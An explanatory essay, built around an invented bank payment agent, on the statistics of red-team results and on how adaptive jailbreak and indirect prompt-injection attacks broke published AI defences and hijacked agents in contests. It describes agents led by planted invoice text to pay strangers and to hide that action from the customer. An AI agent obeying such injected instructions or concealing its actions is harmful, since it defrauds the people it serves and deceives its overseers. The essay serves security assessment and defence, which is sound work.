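# Does periodic red-teaming of deployed AI give assurance against attackers who adapt?

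## What are periodic red-teaming, assurance and an adaptive adversary?

Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system, in which people imitate real adversaries to find weaknesses before those adversaries do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams to computer security in the 1980s, and AI developers took up the practice widely after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The term has also become broader. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks on AI, defines red-teaming as structured testing that "often" uses adversarial methods, so tests with no imagined enemy can also count. The older, narrower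 sense is the useful one for anyone who wants protection against attackers.

Suppose a bank has a customer-service AI agent that can read account data and start payments. A red team attacks the agent for four weeks each year and writes a report. The bank repairs what it can, and the agent keeps serving customers for the other 48 weeks.

An agent of this kind is software that prompts a language model repeatedly. The model's output selects a function ("list recent transactions", "pay this bill"), the software runs the function, and the result goes into the next prompt. The bank in the example is invented, but real banks offer similar assistants. In March 2026 Starling, a British bank, gave its personal customers an assistant that can organise bill payments, according to The Next Web's *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things* (2026). The Paypers' *Starling Bank rolls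 out agentic AI financial assistant in the UK* adds that it can also set up automatic transfers into savings and that it runs on Google's Gemini model. At DBS in Singapore, about 350,000 corporate customers can use an assistant that looks up transactions and completes selected banking requests, according to finews.asia's *DBS Turns Virtual Assistants Into Banking Agents*.

### Ways into the agent

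A customer can attack the agent through the chat window. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its safeguards forbid. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The customer might persuade the agent to exceed a payment limit or, if its functions can access other customers' accounts, to show someone else's balance. Some jailbreaks are universal, meaning that one input works for many forbidden requests.

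In a prompt injection the customer is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an invoice, and waits. The customer asks the agent to settle this month's bills, the agent reads the invoice, and the money goes to a stranger. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line by whose intent the attacker defeats: the designer's in a jailbreak, the user's in a prompt injection. (Vassilev and colleagues would call the invoice attack "indirect" prompt injection, because the attacker never deals with the agent in person.)

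*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why an AI agent might follow instructions hidden in an invoice. A language model takes in one stream of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nothing in that process separates the bank's instructions from the contents of the invoice. SQL injection looks similar, in that text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it by writing queries so that the database never treats a user's text as a command. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent fix for language models, and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker can directly use the agent's tools, including the bank's payment function.

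A small change to the code often removes an ordinary software bug. But a working prompt injection is one of a very large family of similar attacks, so the bank can block that one text and still be vulnerable to the others. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) recommend in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that red teams report such weaknesses as whole classes, with each working attack as an instance.

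The agent also sits inside ordinary software, including the login, the database permissions and the interface that carries payment orders. An attacker who finds a hole there doesn't need to trick the model. Sinha and colleagues point out that attackers target the weakest component, whether or not it is AI. But the review they draw on, which covered 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about conventional cyber red teams, found no paper describing a cyber team that exploited an AI component, and the AI teams reported none of the scanning and vulnerability analysis that cyber teams do routinely. A bank that hires only one sort of team has therefore tested only part of its agent. Hiring both may not be enough if they work separately, since components that are secure alone can still fail in combination.

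Potential attackers differ in what they can access. An account holder can send the agent as many messages as the bank allows. A fraudster without an account can still control a document that the agent will read. An employee of the bank or of a supplier may know the system prompt (the standing instructions that the bank gives the model) and the filters' rules. Majumdar and colleagues note that most AI experts don't consider insiders. These roles soon overlap, because opening an account costs little and a fraudster can use one to rehearse an attack before sending anything to a victim.

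### When to test

The bank tests once a year, but it could have chosen a different timing. We distinguish four timings because much of the argument about assurance depends on them.

One-off pre-deployment evaluation happens only before release. Periodic red-teaming is repeated at set intervals, whether or not anything has changed, and banks already test their conventional systems this way. Trigger-based red-teaming follows an event, such as the bank giving the agent a new function, a supplier replacing the model, or somebody publishing a new attack. If the bank's assistant runs on another company's model, as Starling's does, some of these events will happen outside the bank. Continuous testing runs all the time on the system in use and is usually automated.

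A bank can combine periodic and trigger-based tests. A Reserve Bank of India committee (RBI, 2025) recommended that financial firms red-team their AI throughout its life, test riskier applications more often and more thoroughly, and consider trigger-based tests as well. An agent that moves money would presumably be among the riskiest applications.

Annual exercises are still attractive because manual red-teaming takes skilled people, long planning and a lot of time. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents automation as the way to make assessment continuous. But as of late 2025, Nasr and colleagues report, expert humans still routinely found attacks where automated methods had failed. The bank may therefore have to choose between a few weeks of testing by skilled people and a year of weaker automated testing.

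People use the terms in this area loosely. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024) is a short memo to an incoming US administration from a non-profit that runs government research centres. It calls for "recurring" red-teaming in one place and "continuous" red-teaming in another, without distinguishing the two. For the bank, continuous red-teaming would cover 48 more weeks a year than recurring red-teaming.

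### Attackers who adapt

Two red teams given the same four weeks can do entirely different work. Suppose the bank has put a filter in front of its agent to catch injected instructions.

A static test uses a fixed set of known attacks, whatever the defence. The team might send 500 published injections and find that the filter stops them all. How impressive that is depends on where the 500 came from. According to Nasr and colleagues, researchers commonly reuse collections of attacks that worked against some earlier model when they were published. The people who built the filter may well have had the same collections.

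A generic automated attack uses a search program to produce new inputs. The program generates candidates, scores the agent's responses and uses the scores to generate better candidates. The weakness is that the team runs an algorithm from earlier work without adapting it to the defence being tested, often with limited computing power.

An adaptive adversary studies the defence, changes method in response and keeps trying. For example, an attacker who discovers a filter works out what it lets through, writes attacks for that gap and adjusts them according to the results. People can do this by hand or with a search program rebuilt for the particular filter. An attack is adaptive if it responds to the defence, whether or not it is automated. Vassilev and colleagues say that a defence has to hold against unforeseen attacks, so the people who propose it should also try to break it. They observe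 that new defences often look very strong and then fail quickly against an unfamiliar type of attack.

Security engineers also assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues cite Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote on military ciphers in 1883, for this convention. They keep it because a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the attacker's ignorance. The assumption is practical too, because the bank cannot keep its filter secret for long. Staff leave, the supplier may sell the same product to other banks, and every account holder can send messages and see which ones get through. A good result that depends on secrecy no longer holds once the secret gets out, and the bank may never learn of the leak.

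This is arguably too harsh. Nasr and colleagues also grant their attacker a large amount of computing power, which they say is because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. The bank cares a great deal about how hard it is, since a fraudster who must spend £50,000 to steal £5,000 will go elsewhere. Majumdar and colleagues also mention that real attacks are often less sophisticated than the ones in academic papers. The bank should probably accept half of the convention. It should assume that the attacker knows the design, because it cannot prevent that, but it should state how much effort it expects an attacker to make, so that people can debate the estimate.

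A good red team adapts from hour to hour during the four weeks, but stops when the exercise ends. Attackers can keep adapting for the rest of the year, and they can read whatever researchers publish in that time.

### What an assurance claim has to name

Assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, resting on evidence and argument. MITRE uses the same two words, "justified confidence", for AI systems that work effectively at an acceptable level of risk. Most of the difficulty lies in the claim. Here are two sentences that the bank's security chief might put before the board:

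> We red-teamed the agent in March.

> Until the end of September, version 4.2 of the agent, with its current functions and filters, will not start a payment the customer did not ask for, even if a fraudster with an ordinary account who knows the design spends 600 hours trying.

The sentence about March records an activity. It would be true if the testers had been hopeless, and equally true if they had emptied an account before lunch. The sentence about September is a forecast, and it could turn out false, which is why a board would want it. (Engineers call the written argument for a claim of this sort a safety case.)

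The forecast names a system version, a class of attacker, an amount of effort and a period, and it is meaningless without all four. Without the version, nobody can tell whether the claim still holds after the supplier's next update. If the class of attacker is missing, a customer trying to trick the agent in the chat window and an insider who has the filter's rules count as the same threat. The amount of effort matters because attackers can exceed it. Four testers who work 40-hour weeks for four weeks put in 640 hours, and fifty fraudsters who each spend five hours a week on the agent pass that total before the end of their third week. If the fraudsters share what they learn, the bank then faces more effort than its red team applied. The period is difficult to justify because all the evidence dates from March and the claim runs to September.

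Red-teaming gives an indicator of how a model might fail, but that indicator "is often treated as a guarantee", Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) observed in early 2025 after a workshop on AI testing. When a company announces that it will red-team a model for safety, it promises to try to measure something, but its audience concludes that the model will be safe afterwards. According to CSET, a red team can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, and its result applies only to the time and conditions of the test. CSET concludes that nobody should treat such results as an assurance of safety or security.

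MITRE, by contrast, calls red-teaming an indispensable part of AI assurance. The two positions are closer than they sound, because CSET has in mind something like a warranty on the whole system, while MITRE wants confidence that the risks are acceptable. MITRE's memo also warns that a red-team exercise and repairs do not make a system generically "safe", only "safer" in the areas that the team examined. CSET would already have settled the matter if assurance meant a warranty, but whether red-teaming justifies confidence in a bounded claim is still open and depends on the evidence. The bank's board, for example, has a report from March. It is now August, the agent has had several updates, and attackers unknown to the bank have been working on it since April. The board needs to know how much confidence the report still justifies, and in which claims.

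## What does a test that finds no successful attack show?

Suppose the bank's March report lists 300 attempts by the red team to get the agent to start a payment that the customer had not asked for, all of which failed. Such attacks could still work. An attack that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would fail 300 times in a row about three times out of four. A clean run can only make higher success rates implausible.

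Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds p. Assume for now that p is the same every time and that the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the upper limit on p is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

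Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet had a particular disaster in the operating theatre, and they give it for samples of more than 30. (For 99% confidence, replace the 3 with 4.6.)

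If a test makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 1% per attempt. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would find no successful attack. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 1%.

The bank's clean result is compatible with a success rate as high as 1% per attempt. At that rate, 500 attempts would all fail with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so an attacker who made that many would get through at least once with a probability of about 99%.

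If the board wants an attacker who makes 500 attempts to have at most a 5% chance of success, (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ has to be at least 0.95, so p can be no more than about 0.0103%, or one in 9,750. To get the upper limit on p down that far, the red team needs about 29,200 clean attempts, some 58 times as many as the attacker makes. This ratio is ln 0.05 divided by ln 0.95, and it stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes. The bank's 300 clean attempts therefore support a 5% limit only for an attacker who makes no more than five attempts.

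| Clean attempts in the test | Upper limit on success per attempt | Attacker's chance over 500 attempts, at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% |
| 29,200 | 0.01% | 5% |

A sceptic could fairly object that 99% is a worst case, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% upper limits in further calculations to be conservative may backfire. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. The factor of 58 does combine two 5% figures.

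The alternative is to start with a range of beliefs about p (a prior) and update it on the evidence. If the bank starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, then after 300 clean attempts the chance that at least one of the next 500 succeeds is 500/801, or 62%. Getting that down to 5% takes about 9,500 clean attempts, 19 times the attacker's 500. Jeffreys' prior, another standard "neutral" starting point, puts more weight on values near zero and one and gives 39%, which is still far too high for a board to call assurance. *The Role of Informative Priors* notes that such neutral priors can conflict, and recommends using whatever real information there is. For the bank, that could be the record of similar agents, if it has one.

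### An attacker who searches

This arithmetic applies to an attacker who draws messages from the same distribution as the testers. A random guess opens a six-digit combination lock one time in a million. Testers who try 29,200 random combinations will very probably (97%) fail every time, and they can report an upper limit of about 0.01% on the chance that a guess succeeds. But if the lock clicks faintly whenever a digit is right, a thief who listens can set the digits one at a time and needs at most 60 tries. The testers' limit is still correct for people who guess at random, but it doesn't apply to this thief.

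An AI agent can leak hints in much the same way. Its refusals may change in wording, or it may carry out half of an instruction before it stops, and the attacker can learn from either that he is getting closer. If he adapts to those hints, his chance of success on the 400th attempt may be very different from his chance on the first. The 3/n formula has no term for this change, and experiments are needed to find out how large it is with real defences.

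The testers' attempts aren't independent either. A single team uses the same habits and tools throughout, and probably the same collection of published attacks. If its 300 attempts were 30 ideas in ten wordings each, and the ten wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the bank has 30 independent trials and the upper limit is about 10%.

Repeating an attempt can be useful, though, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can answer the same message differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak attached, 10,000 times each to five open-weight models with safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 10,000 samples included at least one harmful response for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B,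 the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another model judged the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even very rare errors would add up. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would mark 63% of requests as broken even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo, so its error rate on Olmo's answers was at most about one in 50,000. Unless it was much less accurate on Llama's answers, most of Llama's 74% is real. A tester who sends each request once and counts it as passed has therefore learned rather little about that request.

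The chance that an attempt succeeds also differs from one harmful request to another. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. In this model, after a large number of attempts N, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α, where α depends on how many requests have a chance close to zero. Two systems with the same success rate on the first attempt can therefore have very different success rates after a thousand attempts.

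### The chance of finding something new

Software testers have had to interpret clean results for much longer than AI red teams have. Much of their experience comes from fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks whether any exposes a fault. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a security company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices. He wanted to know how the company decided it had tested a device enough when it had found no vulnerabilities. The certification scheme didn't specify how much testing to do, and individual researchers decided mostly from experience.

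His proposal, which Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, sets out in full, borrows from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest. In one survey, 102 researchers spent 66 person-years collecting 129,494 insects and other arthropods from half a hectare, and sorted them into 6,144 species. How likely is it that the next one belongs to a species nobody has caught yet? The Good-Turing estimate is f₁/n, where n is the number of animals caught and f₁ is the number of species caught exactly once. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have narrowly escaped the net. (The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces the estimate through Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine.)

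In testing, a "species" is a distinct behaviour of the software. Suppose the bank's red team sends 2,000 messages, groups the agent's responses by the sequence of functions it called, and finds 12 sequences that appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next message produces an unseen sequence is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. An unauthorised payment would be an unseen sequence, so the chance that the next message causes one should be no higher than 0.6%.

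The rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.15% for the same 2,000 messages, but 3/n is the same whether those messages explored the agent thoroughly or kept triggering the same behaviour. Good-Turing takes this difference into account by counting singletons, and twelve of them mean that the team was still finding new behaviour when it stopped. Böhme also gives formulas for how many new species another batch of tests would probably uncover, which would help the bank decide whether to pay for a fifth week.

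The estimate gives the chance that an attacker finds something the assessor missed, but Böhme limits it to attackers with similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient tool. It also covers only what the tool can reach. Böhme's example is an Android app with a flaw that appears only when the battery runs low, which a fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find. Similarly, a red team that attacks the bank's agent only through the chat window won't find flaws that attackers could exploit with poisoned invoices. The testers also have to recognise failures. If their software checks only for payments, it will record no failure when a reply contains another customer's balance.

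The estimate also depends on sampling that stays the same throughout the campaign, and good fuzzers don't work like that. A "greybox" fuzzer keeps the inputs that reached new code and modifies them, so its chance of finding a given error rises as it runs. Böhme ran one such fuzzer, AFL, on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found reasonably low bias. But three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators built for non-adaptive fuzzing systematically and substantially understated the true risk. An engineer who stopped when the estimate reached her limit might have needed a campaign orders of magnitude longer to bring the true risk that low.

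A skilled red team resembles the greybox fuzzer because it builds on attacks that nearly worked. It is therefore probably most likely to succeed in the fourth week, just before the exercise ends. Averaging over the four weeks understates what the same team would have achieved in a fifth.

Good-Turing can also overestimate, and Lee and Böhme (2025) show in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* that it does so when behaviours come in bundles. In their example, the 100th test enters an unexplored part of a program and the number of singletons rises from 4 to 1,021. The estimate becomes 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton, which gives 3 out of 100. On eight benchmark programs this cut the median error to a fifth. The bank would want the corrected version, because one new function call by the agent can lead to many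 new behaviours at once. But the corrected estimate still describes the testers' own search, and a fraudster may search differently.

### Forecasting from near misses

Counting only successes treats all failed messages alike, whether they would work one time in 50 or one time in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead measures each message's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that message shows the unwanted behaviour.

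The method ranks the test messages by this probability and extrapolates from the top ten. Suppose that one message in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent halves when the number of messages grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, the best message in 10,000 will work with probability 10⁻¹·⁵, or about 3%, and the best in 100,000 with probability 10⁻⁰·⁷⁵, or about 18%. A tester who saw no success in 1,000 messages could then warn that some of a much larger group of users would find a message that works quite often. In the paper's notation, the score −log(−log p) rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of messages. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record events such as floods, gives reasons to expect such a line under fairly general conditions.

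Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with machine-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 messages to forecast the worst message among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Some misses were very large, so the average error was still about fiftyfold (1.7 orders of magnitude). A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are worse because they give false comfort, whereas overestimates mostly waste effort. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring rule for such forecasts that lets users set how much worse they consider an underestimate.

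The main difficulty for the bank is that the attackers in these experiments did not adapt, and the test messages came from the same source as the deployment messages. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adjust to the model, and that their study did not cover such shifts. They also did not forecast more than three orders of magnitude ahead.

Later work found that the method can underestimate risk even without an adversary. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts that a dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

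They say the straight line forecasts badly when the top scores do not keep rising at the same pace beyond the test set, or when the test set lacks the kinds of message that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, users try to extract a secret password from a model, and 0.32% of the prompts are much stronger attacks that the researchers had optimised by computer. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, so the line drawn through it describes only ordinary prompts, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. When the test prompts came only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. The bank is in roughly this situation if its red team works from old attacks while the fraudsters invent new ones.

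The proposed remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and on the toxic prompts a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. But the training requires samples of the prompts the model will receive in use, and nobody has samples of future attacks.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force also takes many samples. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by altering a model's internal activations to make a less safe copy, collecting harmful answers from the copy, and weighting each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 500 ordinary trials with no harmful answers would give only an upper limit of 0.6%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a bank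 that rents its model would have to ask the supplier to run it. The supplier would also have to repeat it for other wordings, because innocent rewrites of a request changed the probability by several orders of magnitude.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Another approach is to measure the resources a successful attack requires instead of estimating a probability. The red team works until it succeeds, then reports the expert hours, queries or money it used. This allows for adaptation because the measurement continues while the testers study the filter and change their approach.

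Testers can measure the effort an attack takes in hours, queries or money. Hours reflect the scarcity of skilled people. Queries are easier to count, and the bank can limit them. If an attack takes 10,000 refused tries and the bank locks an account after 50 refusals, the attacker needs 200 accounts. Money lets testers compare hours with queries, but the cost of an attack changes as computing gets cheaper and attackers share tools.

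If the budget runs out before a red team finds a successful attack, statisticians call the result censored. The bank's red team spent 640 hours without success, so its time to first success was more than 640 hours. It might have been 641 hours, or there might be no successful attack to find.

A test that finds no successful attack in 640 hours does not support the security chief's claim to the board that the agent would withstand a fraudster who spends 600 hours trying. If success is equally likely in every hour, the rule of three applies to hours as it does to attempts, and the upper limit is 3/640 per hour. At that rate, a fraudster with 600 hours has a 94% chance of succeeding. Lowering that figure to 5% would take about 35,000 hours of testing without a successful attack, or about 55 annual exercises. The constant rate is a crude assumption, because attackers tend to find easy attacks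 early and gain skill later, but a single team that stops at 640 hours provides no evidence for correcting it.

Using several teams would help a great deal. Suppose five teams attack separately. Three succeed, after 40, 90 and 210 hours, and two stop without success when their budget runs out at 640. The median time to success is 210 hours, however long the last two would have needed. Averaging only the successful teams gives 113 hours, which makes the agent look weaker than it is. Counting the other two as if they had succeeded at 640 hours gives an average of 324, which is also too low. The report should list all five results and mark the two that the budget cut short. It should also describe the teams' experience, because an attack that takes 210 hours for people who have never seen such an agent may take 20 for people who have.

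### One success is enough

These difficulties arise only when a test finds no successful attack. If the red team gets the agent to pay a stranger, the bank can replay the attack and watch the money leave the test account. That evidence holds whether or not the attempts were independent, the team was skilled, or its methods resembled a fraudster's. Hamlet and Taylor, whom Böhme cites, take a harsher view of clean results than CSET does. They argue that however long fuzzing runs without finding a vulnerability, it justifies no confidence that the program has none. The 3/n limit doesn't contradict them, because it concerns how often attempts succeed, and a system with a very low success rate can still have a working attack.

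Finding an attack doesn't show how likely anyone else is to find it. Jones and colleagues point out that a tester who optimises hard can turn up failures too rare to occur in practice. That is a reasonable concern when the risk is accidental, such as an ordinary customer stumbling on a strange phrase, but a failure's rarity is much less reassuring against fraudsters, because they optimise too.

A successful attack is firm evidence about the system only until the bank repairs the flaw, because blocking one message may leave its variants working. If the red team then tries 300 variants without success, the upper limit on the success rate is 1%, provided the trials were independent. Variants of a single attack almost certainly are not independent.

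## How do AI defences fare when the attacker adapts to them?

AI defences mostly fare badly against attackers who adapt to them, at least in published research. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original published evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

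Attackers had already broken defences for image classifiers by adapting to them. About a decade earlier, researchers discovered that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many defences followed, some published at top conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Adding a second model to detect manipulated pictures also failed, because an attacker could fool both models at once. Nasr and colleagues found both failures in language models too.

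A convincing test of a language-model defence still takes a lot of skilled human work, because automated attacks on language models are slow and use a lot of compute. This is a change from image defences, which an algorithm using little compute could break better than any person could.

### Twelve defences

The defences fall into four families. Some add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks off trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds wording automatically optimised to block jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters that run as separate models. Data Sentinel and MELON depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's.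 If the agent makes the same function calls, planted instructions probably caused them.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they expected to work best. Often this was a search in which one language model writes an attempt, sees how the target responds and writes a better one. They ran the search on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplace tasks, with up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. (They left out AgentDojo's banking tasks as relatively unrealistic for agents at the time. Starling launched its assistant five months later.)

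The table covers the seven defences that were added to several models. The static attack is a single published template, and the search column gives the share of scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
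| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with any of the defences or with none. A bank that relied on this test would have got eight identical clean results and couldn't have told a good filter from no filter. The search then succeeded in 47% to 81% of the scenarios.

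Some of the defences helped. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few banks would accept.

The other five defences did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which trains the attacking model on its own results, had a success rate of 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, and it worked in every case tried against StruQ. It also got a model protected by Data Sentinel to do the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

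The MELON experiment also showed that keeping the defence secret helped only a little. On the model Llama-3.3-70B, an attacker who knew nothing about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% for one who had its paper and code.

When a model attacked the Data Sentinel defence, its first, simple attempts all failed. It then found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them into an attack that exploited details of the defence. A tester who stopped after n early failures would have calculated an upper limit of 3/n on the attack's success rate, and that limit would soon have been useless. Feedback made this refinement possible. Nasr and colleagues explain that if an attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, the search is essentially random.

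### What the percentages count

These figures don't give a fair ranking of the 12 defences. The researchers largely followed the procedure in each defence's original paper, so the tasks and the criteria for success differ. An attack succeeds against Circuit Breakers if the model gives a harmful answer, against StruQ if it produces a particular phrase, and on AgentDojo if it takes an action the attacker wanted.

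Even for one defence, the measured success rate depends on whether the tester counts attempts or goals. Alongside the automated attacks, the researchers held a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The participants didn't know which models they were attacking or whether any defence was in place. On one task with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. The 0.4% can't be compared directly with the search attack's 89% success rate against MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the share of scenarios where the attack reached its goal. If each attempt independently had a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 800 attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

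The contestants defeated every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A bank that hires one red team gets the equivalent of a few of these contestants, possibly without the best one.

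### A contest with 13 targets

Gray Swan, a security company, ran a larger contest for three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. Over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents by indirect prompt injection, and at least one attempt succeeded against each of the 13 models, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, and it helped to analyse the data.)

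The differences between models were large. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 0.5% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants attacked Gemini successfully in all 37 of the main scenarios and Opus in 13. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the paper's co-authors, but the organisers hid the models' names from the contestants, so favouritism is an unlikely explanation. General ability doesn't explain much either, because its correlation with resistance to attack was weak and not statistically significant.

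An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its headline success rate. Concealment matters to a bank because a customer who sees the agent mention a strange payment might get the money back, but the payment goes out either way.

In other ways, the contest made attacks easier. Attackers could see the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice usually wouldn't have that information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the attack success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. They didn't test attackers who continue the conversation and adjust to the agent's replies.

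For every model, successes accumulated roughly in a straight line as attempts increased, so the contestants weren't running out of attacks when the contest closed. For some models the line steepened after several thousand attempts, possibly because people had started reusing a method that worked. If each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus, 300 independent attempts would all fail 22% of the time. A red team no better than the average contestant could therefore easily have made 300 clean attempts, as the bank's did, against Opus, the most resistant model in the contest.

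After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, although there were only 44 such attacks. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry. Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for attacks developed on DeepSeek-R1.

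A fraudster can therefore practise on the toughest publicly available model, where the bank can't see him, and then send the bank's agent only the messages that worked. The bank would see just a handful of messages, so if it estimated his effort by counting attempts against its own agent, its estimate would be much too low.

### Expert hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures defences by how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts got both systems to answer requests about biological misuse, but it took them 10 minutes with one and more than seven hours with the other, about 40 times as long.

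This is the best public evidence that developers can make attacks harder. AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of protection, such as further safety training, monitoring while the model answers, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. But the evidence is a comparison of two tests, and the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes it sound more like a general trend by describing a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". AISI itself stresses that progress has been uneven. Some recent systems still gave way to basic jailbreaks that anyone could find. In *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies said that jailbreaking took about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and about five hours for others.

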